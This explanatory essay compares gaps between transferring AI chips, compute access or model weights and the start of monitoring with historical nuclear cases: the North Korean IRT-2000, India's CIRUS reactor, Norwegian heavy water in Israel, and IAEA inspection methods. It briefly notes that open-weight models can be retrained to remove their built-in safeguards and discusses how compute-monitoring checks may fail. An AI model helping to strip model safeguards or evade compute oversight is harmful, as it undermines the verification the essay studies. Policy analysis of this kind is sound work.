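# Transfers of AI capabilities before safeguards exist: how monitoring gaps arise and how they can be closed

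## What a monitoring gap is and how one opens

A monitoring gap is the time between the transfer of a powerful capability and the start of effective checks on how the recipient uses it. In AI, the capability may be a shipment of specialised chips, rented time on chips in someone else's data centre, or the file containing a trained model. Gaps arise because governments and companies often make the transfer first and work out the checks later. Nuclear suppliers sometimes did the same, as the case of one small Soviet reactor shows.

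North Korea obtained the reactor, an IRT-2000 research model, around mid-1964 under a 1959 treaty with the Soviet Union, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. Dreicer (2000), in *How Much Plutonium Could Have been Produced in the DPRK IRT Reactor?*, dates its first chain reaction to August 1965. International inspectors had no right to enter. In 1974 the operators doubled its power to 4 megawatts and replaced fuel enriched to 10% with fuel enriched to 80%, according to Goldman, Adelfang and O'Kelly's *Possible Cooperative Projects for Utilization of the DPRK's IRT-2000 Research Reactor*. In 1975 North Korea separated about 300 milligrams of plutonium from fuel irradiated there. That is far too little for a bomb, as the anti-nuclear group WISE (2003) notes, but enough to show that the country could separate plutonium. The agreement allowing inspections came on 20 July 1977, and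 WISE dates the inspections to 1978. North Korea admitted the 1975 separation only in the early 1990s.

The delivery of the reactor was the *transfer*, the point at which a recipient gains a capability it can use. It gave North Korea *custody*, meaning possession. The North Korean scientists who had trained at the Soviet institute in Dubna had at most *access*, the use of equipment that someone else possesses.

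*Safeguards* are agreed measures that let an outside party check that the recipient uses the capability only as permitted. One example is *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (1977), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In it, North Korea promised the agency not to use the reactor, its Soviet fuel or anything produced with them for military purposes. The agency would keep an inventory and send inspectors. North Korea would report new fuel within two weeks of receiving it, and the two sides had three months to settle detailed procedures. The Soviet Union is not a party to the agreement, though Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) report that it wanted the reactor safeguarded.

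### Weights, chips and computing power

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called *weights*, which a training process adjusts little by little until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's data, staff or training budget. A copy works as well as the original and can itself be copied, so one copy outside the developer's control is enough to supply everyone else.

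*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written from inside the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant by rewarding good results. Running the finished model costs far less per answer than training did, but it is no longer a negligible part of the total cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of developers' recent progress has come from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

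Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took far less, according to Kaplan's figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026).

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is based on how fast a chip could work rather than how much work it has done. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add steps in trillions per second (each step is two operations), multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A data centre's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to pass the 12 million threshold in a US rule of November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Four racks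 of Nvidia's newer GB300 system also pass it.

Converting between the two measures requires knowing how long the chips run. Dividing an H100's TPP by 16 gives about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that peak rate, which real training runs do not reach, 758 H100s would need a little over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would need about four months. This is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues take "large-scale" use to mean thousands of chips working for months in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

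*Remote access* means using chips in a data centre over a network, usually by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware. Unlike with a reactor, the party that decides what the chips do can be outside the country that holds them. An inspector who counts chips in a Malaysian data centre learns where the hardware is, but may learn nothing about whose model is training on it.

### Five ways a gap opens

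The simplest way a monitoring gap opens is that no rule covers the transfer. The North Korean reactor ran for twelve years without one. A promise of peaceful use with no right of inspection is hardly better, as Canada learned from the research reactor it supplied to India. For rented computing power, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had long advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance. It therefore seemed that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them in neighbouring countries. BIS now interprets a 2023 rule as having already prohibited some of these rentals, which National Law Review expects will surprise many companies. But if the companies covered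 by the prohibition could not recognise it, it is unlikely to have led to much monitoring.

A monitoring gap can also open when a rule is agreed before it applies. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but the safeguards agreement that membership required entered into force only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). During those six years the country brought a second, home-built reactor into operation and began building a large plant capable of separating plutonium. AI rules have had much shorter delays. In January 2025 BIS extended its chip controls and added new ones on the unpublished weights of certain AI models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the changes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

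BIS then opened a gap in a different way, by withdrawing that rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, before a replacement existed. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, about eighteen months before issuing the successor. The successor covers chips and remote access. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS removed the control on model weights altogether. Recipients can also end monitoring. In December 2002, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors out, all within a week.

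Rules can be in force while nobody is able to check compliance. In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a *baseline declaration*, a first full statement of what it held. Inspectors found that the declared plutonium did not match the nuclear waste, which suggested that there was more plutonium. They could not establish *completeness*, whether the declaration covered everything. North Korea refused them access to two sites that might have settled the question, and then refused a formal special inspection in 1993. The agency concluded that it has "never had the complete picture".

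An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that operators accurately declare how they use computing power and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. They describe six kinds of checks, including security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Many of the technical checks do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker. A treaty signed tomorrow would therefore start with a monitoring gap that only engineering could close.

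Finally, monitoring may stop at handover. A traditional export check covers the buyer's identity and intentions, and the exporter's duties largely end when the goods arrive. But a data centre that served local banks in March can serve a Chinese AI developer in June without anything crossing a border. The November 2026 rule is meant to address this. If an operator starts giving covered customers access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even for chips installed earlier. National Law Review therefore advises suppliers to look for changes in use after delivery, not only at export. How well that works depends heavily on the records data centres keep about their customers.

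### Length, exposure and reversibility

The length of a gap is a subtraction:

L = M − T

where T is the date of transfer and M the date on which effective monitoring starts. If it never starts, L simply keeps growing. Most disagreements are about M. Dreicer counts twelve years for the North Korean reactor, from first operation to the 1977 agreement. Counting from delivery to the first inspections gives nearly fourteen. And Dreicer is unsure that even 1977 is late enough, because the IAEA's criteria before 1996 did not stringently cover research reactors below 25 megawatts.

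Exposure is what the recipient could have done unobserved. It grows with the length of the gap, the quantity transferred and the difficulty of undoing the transfer. For a machine that produces something at a limited rate, length and quantity set an upper limit on exposure. Dreicer assumes that a reactor produces 0.30 to 0.40 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day and runs at 22% of its yearly capacity. It would then produce about 0.06 kilograms a year at 2 megawatts and about 0.11 at 4 megawatts. Nine years at 2 megawatts and three at 4 give an upper limit of 0.8 kilograms, a tenth of the 8 kilograms that Dreicer uses as a benchmark. If the operators had secretly run the reactor at one and a half times its declared power, the upper limit would have been 1.2 kilograms.

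The same calculation works for chips. Over eighteen months, 758 H100s at their 16-bit peak could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of 10²⁶. Kaplan's figures make that less reassuring than it would have sounded a few years ago. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum writer backslashN (2026) argues that the figures are a problem for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Kaplan's claim covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more. This narrows the worry but doesn't remove it, because the less computing a capable model needs, the more a gap of a given length and size exposes.

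Length and quantity matter much less once a transfer is irreversible, and here the three kinds of AI transfer differ sharply.

Access is the easiest kind of transfer to reverse, because the provider can cut it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. The company could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Cutting access stops further use, but users keep what they have already obtained, which for a customer who rented chips may include the weights of a finished model.

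Chips are harder to retrieve, but someone can in principle still find them, and they become outdated. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 chip can serve eight times as many AI agents as an H200, Nvidia's top chip about two generations earlier. It expects the next step up to multiply capacity by about 2.2 again. These figures come from modelling, and when Epoch AI tried the GB300 on a real model, the chip reached about half the predicted throughput. Even so, a batch of chips that escaped monitoring becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power every year, and a late rule can still apply to it. The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already serve covered customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

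Once a model's weights are published, a monitoring gap of one day exposes about as much as a gap of ten years, so only checks in place before release make a real difference. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights for anyone to download, and others can then retrain the model to get around its built-in safeguards, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect if the thief passed them on. Newer models will overtake an old one, but the old one does not get worse, and better chips make it cheaper to run.

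### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Historical cases show that a sequence of events happened and what the recipient later admitted, but they are less reliable on quantities. Dreicer puts the upper limit on plutonium from the North Korean reactor's full 31 years at about 4 kilograms using the declared figures and 14.6 kilograms using the most pessimistic assumptions, and it remains unclear whether anyone ever ran the reactor above its declared power. Statistical studies compare many transfers and can show whether countries that received help went on to seek weapons more often than others. But suppliers choose whom to help, so a correlation may partly reflect that choice.

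For AI, much of the evidence so far comes from observing markets and shipments. For example, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Such data can show that hardware was diverted, but not what it computed afterwards. Technical tests can establish that a monitoring device works against the attacks its testers tried, on the hardware they had, but not whether a rival state would let anyone install it. Design studies, such as the one by Baker and colleagues, which drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, can identify what a working system would need and which parts are missing. They cannot establish how long the missing parts will take to build, so M, the date on which effective monitoring could begin, remains unknown.

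## Nuclear supplies delivered before inspection existed

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would exchange even basic scientific literature on atomic energy only once effective, enforceable safeguards against its destructive use were possible. This was their first nuclear policy, and it would have left no monitoring gap. Eight years later the United States reversed the order of safeguards before sharing. By the end of 1959 it had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, while the IAEA still had no inspection system in force. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives the fullest account of the change. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding statute and then worked there for 24 years, so this is an insider's history, though often critical.

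### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

Waiting for safeguards failed because the great powers couldn't agree on any. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and offered to give up its own weapons once the authority was working. The official report behind this plan had concluded that inspection alone would not be enough if governments ran their nuclear programmes as they liked. The Soviet Union wanted states to destroy their weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. A UN commission debated the proposals for more than two years, over some 200 sessions, and gave up. Meanwhile, Congress had prohibited any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until safeguards existed.

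Other countries developed nuclear technology anyway. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Canada was running a large research reactor, and Norway and the Netherlands, which had not taken part in the wartime bomb project, had built a smaller one together. American companies began to worry about losing markets.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a program, later known as Atoms for Peace, in which a new international agency would hold nuclear material donated from military stockpiles and distribute it for peaceful uses. He presented it as an advantage that the program could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of first negotiating a worldwide inspection system. Soviet diplomats asked how the United States would stop weapons material from spreading. Gerard Smith, who took part in the talks, recalled that the best answer the Americans could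 give was that "ways could be found".

Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow nuclear cooperation agreements, and the first, with Turkey, followed in May 1955. Most of the American agreements provided for US safeguards, which the United States expected to hand over to the International Atomic Energy Agency later. The Soviet Union, which had 26 agreements by 1968, asked for no inspections. Its customers promised peaceful use and had to return their used fuel, which contains the plutonium a reactor produces. A country that returns all its used fuel has no plutonium to separate, but without inspectors the supplier had to rely on the customer's word that it had returned everything. In 1975, North Korea separated plutonium from fuel irradiated in a Soviet-supplied reactor.

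Knowledge spread even faster than equipment. At a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955, France published the closely guarded method for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and no later agreement could make it secret again.

### The first inspection rules

The IAEA began work in 1957 with a wide mandate but few nuclear supplies to safeguard. Its statute required a country to accept safeguards only if that country received help through the agency, and members did not have to demand safeguards on their own exports. The agency's reach therefore depended on how much nuclear trade passed through it, and hardly any did. The United States had pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but the agency received almost none of it. Washington preferred to supply its partners directly. Many members of Congress wanted to choose who received American material, and the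 agency had no effective safeguards system to offer them. Having almost nothing to inspect also made such a system harder to build.

In 1958 the United States went further and accepted Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six West European countries, as the inspector of American supplies to those countries. Fischer regards this as a serious setback because it denied the Soviet Union any view into West Germany's nuclear industry, and so any reason to help build the IAEA's system. The Soviet Union instead sided with the system's critics, especially India. The IAEA's board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for a safeguards division.

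The resulting rules were modest. In January 1959 the board approved ad hoc safeguards for one small Japanese reactor, and in 1961 it adopted a general system for reactors of up to 100 megawatts. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, including their names and what they planned to inspect. Fischer (2007) points out in *Nuclear Safeguards* that the host government could also choose the inspectors' airport and route and have officials accompany them everywhere. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

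In 1963, the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support IAEA safeguards. Fischer thinks the main reason was concern about West Germany, but the Soviet Union had also just fallen out with China after helping it towards a bomb. The board extended the rules to reactors of any size in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

The United States could now hand over its bilateral safeguards to the IAEA, and it decided to require IAEA inspection in every new or amended agreement outside Euratom. All its partners except Japan objected at first, because they got on with the American inspectors they knew, whereas the agency might send someone from a hostile country. They gave way because many agreements were due for amendment and they still needed American supplies. Japan signed first, in September 1963, for two large reactors and eleven smaller installations. By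 mid-1970 the agency's board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 countries, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

These handovers replaced one working inspector with another, so they did not have to create a gap in inspection. The damage came from supplies for which the supplier never obtained a proper right of inspection, or obtained one but did not use it.

### The CIRUS reactor in India

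Canada gave India a large research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India would use it for peaceful purposes only, but there was no right of inspection. Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision and trained the operators. India provided the site, labour and local materials. The two governments agreed to settle the fuel supply before the reactor was ready to run.

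The reactor also needed heavy water, which the United States agreed to supply in 1956. India promised to use it for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to a US diplomatic cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974). Neither supplier's terms defined "peaceful".

Supplying the fuel gave Canada one more chance to obtain safeguards. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showing an American official a confidential letter to Prime Minister Nehru that set out the terms. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two sides would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian elements, although the letter acknowledged that nobody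 could tell this apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor. India could offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair price, but did not have to.

The American official, Robert Winfree, told Williamson he thought Canada had no safeguards at all. Speaking off the record, Williamson largely agreed. He said the head of Canada's state nuclear company had negotiated the terms with Homi Bhabha, who led India's programme, before the Canadian foreign ministry knew about them. By the time safeguards came up, Canada was so "enmeshed" in the project that it had to accept whatever terms it could get. Three days later, Williamson argued that Canada could not add safeguards in a supplementary agreement because the 1956 agreement contained none. If Canada had insisted, he said, India would have finished the reactor alone and used Indian fuel. The reactor might then have failed,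 damaging Canada's reputation.

That defence is weaker than it looks. Winfree replied that when the United States found such an omission, it tried to fix it in the next contract. And if Canada really expected the reactor to fail without Canadian fuel and advisers, it still had leverage over India because it could withhold them. Canada gave up that leverage partly because it had tied its prestige to the reactor's success. The memorandum records only Williamson's side of the Canadian debate, but he had little reason to make his government look worse than it was.

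### How much plutonium CIRUS could make

Dreicer's method for the North Korean reactor also works for CIRUS. It multiplies thermal power by full-power days and by the grams of plutonium produced per megawatt-day. CIRUS had a power of 40 megawatts, and its yield per megawatt-day can be roughly estimated from Israel's 24-megawatt Dimona reactor, which also used natural uranium and heavy water. Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987) puts Dimona's normal output at 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. If that means 365 full-power days, the yield is 8,000 ÷ (24 × 365), or about 0.91 grams per megawatt-day. It would be somewhat higher if the reactor stopped for part of the year.

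Dreicer's 8-kilogram benchmark is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

| Full-power days in a year | Plutonium from CIRUS (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 219 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 329 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| 365 | 13.3 | 1.7 |

Published estimates fall within this range. The newspaper Dawn gives 6.6 kilograms as the lower end of the reactor's annual output, which corresponds to running at full power for half the year. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that Canadian experts in 1968 thought India could make up to 12 kilograms a year. At full power, CIRUS could produce a significant quantity in a little over seven months. It would have needed about 22 days to make 0.8 kilograms, which Dreicer calculated as the North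 Korean reactor's upper limit for twelve years. CIRUS was at least ten times as powerful, and its natural uranium yielded more plutonium per megawatt-day than North Korea's enriched fuel, because plutonium forms from uranium-238 and enriched fuel contains less of it.

Eleven years at 6.6 to 12 kilograms a year would yield 73 to 132 kilograms. That is enough for 18 to 33 modern bombs at about 4 kilograms each, the amount *Foreign Policy* assumes. In January 1972, US State Department analysts judged that India could make 20 to 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified files. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes steady operation from the first year.

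### What Canada learned, and the test of 1974

The suppliers had warning. In May 1964 US intelligence had no evidence of an Indian weapons programme, but concluded from the frequent fuel changes at the reactor that India could begin developing weapons if it chose to, according to Business Insider's *US report says India was in a position to develop nuclear weapons*. Frequent changes matter because plutonium left in a reactor for a long time becomes less suitable for bombs. Canadian inspectors visiting in June 1968 found that India had irradiated some fuel so lightly that it would yield weapons-grade plutonium, Firstpost reports.

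In late 1970 the United States told India that using plutonium from CIRUS in a "peaceful nuclear explosion" would break the heavy water agreement. Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. At about that time India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. The National Security Archive reports that Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. Schneider records that in 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

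India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called the test peaceful. The State Department had predicted two years earlier that India would make this argument. On the day of the test, Schneider reviewed Indian officials' public statements about nuclear explosives and found no deception in them; India had read the 1956 wording differently.

Better inspection alone would therefore not have been enough. Inspectors could have counted every gram of plutonium at CIRUS without finding anything that India accepted as a violation, because India did not accept even the explosion as one. India's reading was also less eccentric at the time than it now seems, since, as Fischer notes, interest was growing in nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. But civilian and military nuclear explosives are not significantly different technically, so a promise that allows civilian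 explosives cannot prevent military ones.

CIRUS never came under IAEA safeguards, and according to Dawn it produced much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile. The reactor ran from 1960 until 2010 (National Security Archive, *Canada “Unsettled” by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing “Nuclear Device”*), so the monitoring gap lasted about 50 years.

### Norway's heavy water in Israel

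Norway obtained the inspection right that Canada had failed to get, and it made almost no difference.

Heavy water slows the neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them, which allows the reactor to run on natural uranium. The reactor can therefore make plutonium without enriched uranium. Foreign Policy puts the loss of heavy water at only about 0.5% a year for a reactor like Dimona, which France secretly built for Israel. In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes, slightly more than Dimona needed at its rated power.

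Israel promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes, to ask permission before passing it on, and to allow inspection wherever it was in use. The agreement was secret, but a contemporary record confirms its main terms. In the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959), a Norwegian official explains that Norway could end the sale if Israel broke the safeguards clause. The two governments could also agree to transfer the inspections to the IAEA later. The Norwegian company Noratom had bought the water back from Britain, to which it had originally sold it. That let Norway avoid issuing an export licence, which it feared would cause political trouble and harm a Norwegian fertiliser business in Egypt. (*Foreign Policy* tells this part differently, with the foreign ministry quietly approving a licence.)

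Norway inspected the heavy water once, in 1961. That inspection could establish at most that Israel still had the water, because the Dimona reactor, where it could be misused, did not start up until 1963. Norway did not ask to inspect the water again for 26 years. It also did not transfer the inspections to the IAEA, even though the agency had carried out its first inspection in Norway in 1962.

Publicity finally moved the Norwegian government to act. In the autumn of 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, described the site's plutonium factory to the *Sunday Times*. In November the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against nuclear proliferation, revealed Norway's right to inspect. Its director also wrote the *Foreign Policy* article, so most details of what followed come from one party to the dispute. Norway first asked for an IAEA inspection in February 1987.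 According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, Israel replied in April that the agency was biased and that nobody could now distinguish the Norwegian water from Israel's other stocks. Israel formally refused at the end of September.

The argument about tracing the water was partly right, because Norwegian heavy water is chemically the same as any other, and Israel had also imported 3.9 tonnes from the United States. But inspectors could tell whether the water had been in a reactor without knowing who supplied it. Irradiation produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and even after treatment, used heavy water contains about 1,000 times as much of it as unused water, according to Foreign Policy. To deal with mixing, the article also proposes inspecting a share of the plutonium equal to the Norwegian share of the water. This rule would have been easy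 to write into the contract in 1959. By 1987 it would have required Israel to open the centre of its weapons programme to inspectors, and Norway had little to offer in return.

In June 1988 negotiators initialled a compromise under which Norway would have inspected about nine tonnes of heavy water away from Dimona, with no access to plutonium and no guarantee that the water was Norwegian. Opposition in the Norwegian parliament stopped it. In April 1990 Israel agreed to sell back 10.5 of the 21 tonnes Norway had supplied, and said that the rest had been lost in operating Dimona. Israel thereby effectively conceded that the water had been in the reactor. Its explanation also implies losses of about 2.5% a year since 1963, five times the rate *Foreign Policy* gives. The Wisconsin Project calculated that about 18.5 tonnes should have remained. Norway recovered half its water, possibly mixed with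 water from another source, and nobody inspected the plutonium, which the Project estimates was enough for about a hundred bombs.

### Did early supply buy influence?

The suppliers had a serious case for not waiting until inspection existed. In 1956 officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission recognised that promoting nuclear energy abroad worked against controlling it, and they doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible. Some estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a single plant were, in Fischer's word, "astronomically" high. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because withdrawal wouldn't prevent proliferation and would leave the field to suppliers who cared less about preventing it. The United States also had a Cold War motive. Senator John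 Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union brought atomic energy to Asia first, "we shall have lost the battle".

Some of what followed supports Hall. When Canada insisted on safeguards for uranium it was offering France, the deal collapsed, and in 1963 France bought uranium from South Africa without safeguards at a third of the Canadian price. Supply also led many countries to accept inspection. Nearly all of America's partners accepted the transfer to IAEA inspectors, though nearly all disliked it. Fischer writes that even India, the system's leading critic, came to accept IAEA safeguards once it saw that they were a condition of getting American civilian technology. Canada also got better terms on its next big Indian project, the Rajasthan power station, for which the IAEA published a safeguards agreement.

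But in each of these successes the supplier still had something to deliver, and countries accepted inspectors to obtain the next reactor or load of fuel. A supplier keeps this leverage if the customer depends on imported enriched fuel. But a customer with a finished reactor and its own uranium needs little more, since even its heavy water loses only half a percent a year. At CIRUS and Dimona the suppliers delivered durable goods early and then had little left to bargain with.

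Past help also did little to restrain the recipients. India tested despite warnings from Canada and the United States and efforts by the Soviet Union to discourage it. The Soviet Union fared worse with China, which had become hostile to its former supplier by the time it tested in 1964. Khrushchev later wrote that his country had given the Chinese almost everything they asked for and had packed a prototype bomb for shipment before cancelling, though Fischer warns that Khrushchev was not always reliable.

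Suppliers' fear of losing the buyer also varied in strength. France could find uranium in several places. *Foreign Policy* reports that only the United States and Norway had heavy water to export in the early 1960s, and both officially opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. The two governments could have agreed on common terms, but Norway was the easier source. The Wisconsin Project notes that American heavy water came with inspection rights and Norwegian water usually did not. Norway imported 16 tonnes of American heavy water for its reactor at Halden, which freed its own production for sale at a higher price.

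Weak terms also spread from one supplier to another, a harm missing from the argument for early supply. Winfree told Williamson in 1960 that Bhabha had already suggested similar wording to the United States. Winfree expected that if other countries learned what Canada had accepted, they would soften their own demands, and American manufacturers would then press Washington to do the same. The Canadian and Indian governments both wanted to keep the letter secret. Secrecy limited the damage to other negotiations, but as the Norwegian case shows, it also removed the public pressure that might have made a supplier enforce its rights.

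Fischer believes that governments decided whether to build weapons mainly on how they saw their security, and that neither denial nor export controls determined which countries did so. That is plausible for the final choice, but less so for its timing, which depended on having a source of plutonium. India could perhaps have built its own reactor, as Canada feared in 1960, but it would have had to do so without Canadian engineers and American heavy water.

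### The export rules that followed

After the Indian test, Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union took over as supplier. Hall had predicted that a refusal would send the buyer elsewhere, which seems to have happened here. But according to the National Security Archive, Moscow was careful to sell India only technology under safeguards. By the mid-1970s, switching suppliers no longer necessarily meant avoiding inspection.

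The main exporting countries, meeting in London, then standardised and tightened their rules. The most important addition was to apply safeguards to exported designs for sensitive plants, such as those that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, as well as to the hardware. If a buyer copied an imported plant, it had to place the copy under IAEA safeguards too. West Germany's agreement with Brazil went further, requiring Brazil for 20 years to declare any plant that used essentially the same process, whether or not it had copied the German design. Fischer observes that this depends largely on the buyer's honesty, or on intelligence reports, and that nobody has ever tested it.

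The IAEA also dealt with the ambiguity that India had used. Its older agreements banned the use of safeguarded items for "any military purpose". In 1975, nineteen years after the CIRUS agreement, the agency persuaded Spain to confirm in an exchange of letters that the ban covered every kind of nuclear explosive. It wrote the same condition, which took only a few lines, into later agreements with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

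The new rules had some effect on deals already under way. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plutonium-extraction plant. France cancelled a similar sale to Pakistan, but Pakistan already had the blueprints by then. The rules also did not reliably control how buyers used earlier goods or what they sent on to others. According to the Wisconsin Project, India obtained 15.2 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water through West Germany and Switzerland in 1983 and another 12.5 tonnes through Romania in 1986, all for reactors that no one inspected. Norway ended its heavy water exports in 1988, after a television documentary about where the heavy water had gone.

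## What inspectors could establish after the fact

IAEA inspectors did reach North Korea and South Africa, unlike CIRUS, but they arrived years after the work they most needed to check and had to reconstruct what had happened. They showed that North Korea's official account was wrong, but not by how much, and they largely confirmed South Africa's. Both countries had built the crucial plants themselves, so these are not strictly cases of transfer, but inspectors who arrive late face the same problem whether a plant was transferred or built domestically.

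### How inspection starts

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 18 months to bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from the same history of the agency. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, not just one reactor or shipment.

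The model text for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The country must send an initial report, its baseline declaration, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency turns the report into an inventory and sends inspectors to check it, with at least a week's notice. During these first visits, called ad hoc inspections, inspectors can examine records, measure the material and take samples.

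The initial report lists the nuclear material the country holds on one date, not everything it ever made, and the country has to keep its records for only five years. Ad hoc inspectors may go only where the initial report, or their work checking it, indicates that there is nuclear material. If the agency finds the country's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needs the country's agreement to enter. If the country refuses, the agency's board can declare the access "essential and urgent", and can report the country to the UN Security Council.

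In the early 1990s IAEA officials began to speak of checking the "correctness and completeness" of a declaration. Several of them recall the discussion in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations published by a US government laboratory. A declaration is correct if the country really has what it lists, and complete if it has nothing else. Inspectors can establish correctness by measuring what the country shows them. For completeness they need to work out a sum:

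undeclared material = (produced + imported) − (declared + exported + used up + lost)

Inspectors can directly measure only the declared amount. The other terms are past quantities, and every error in them carries over into the result. A result above zero may therefore mean either hidden material or bad bookkeeping.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's agreement was due by June 1987 but took effect nearly five years late, on 10 April 1992. The initial report followed on 4 May, well before its deadline. Until then, Fischer writes, the IAEA had officially known only about the Soviet research reactor and a small experimental assembly. The report added a home-built reactor, two much larger ones under construction, a fuel factory and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a plant for separating plutonium. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea's foreign minister promised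 the agency could see "anything it likes", including sites not on the list.

The North Koreans showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said they had separated it from damaged fuel rods in 1990, in the only such operation at the plant. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste.

The samples contained a clock. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, one of which, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel also removes the americium, which sets the clock to zero. Americium then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time in years since separation is approximately

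t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would be about 0.05 one year after separation, 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. Plutonium separated in a single operation should give a single date, but the samples contained differing amounts of americium. According to the anti-nuclear physicians' group IPPNW (2023), the IAEA concluded from this that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied it.

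The method can give the wrong date. Plutonium looks too old if some americium survives the separation, and a mixture of two batches gives a date between theirs. Neither error can make plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1991, but purifying it a second time could, without adding any new plutonium.

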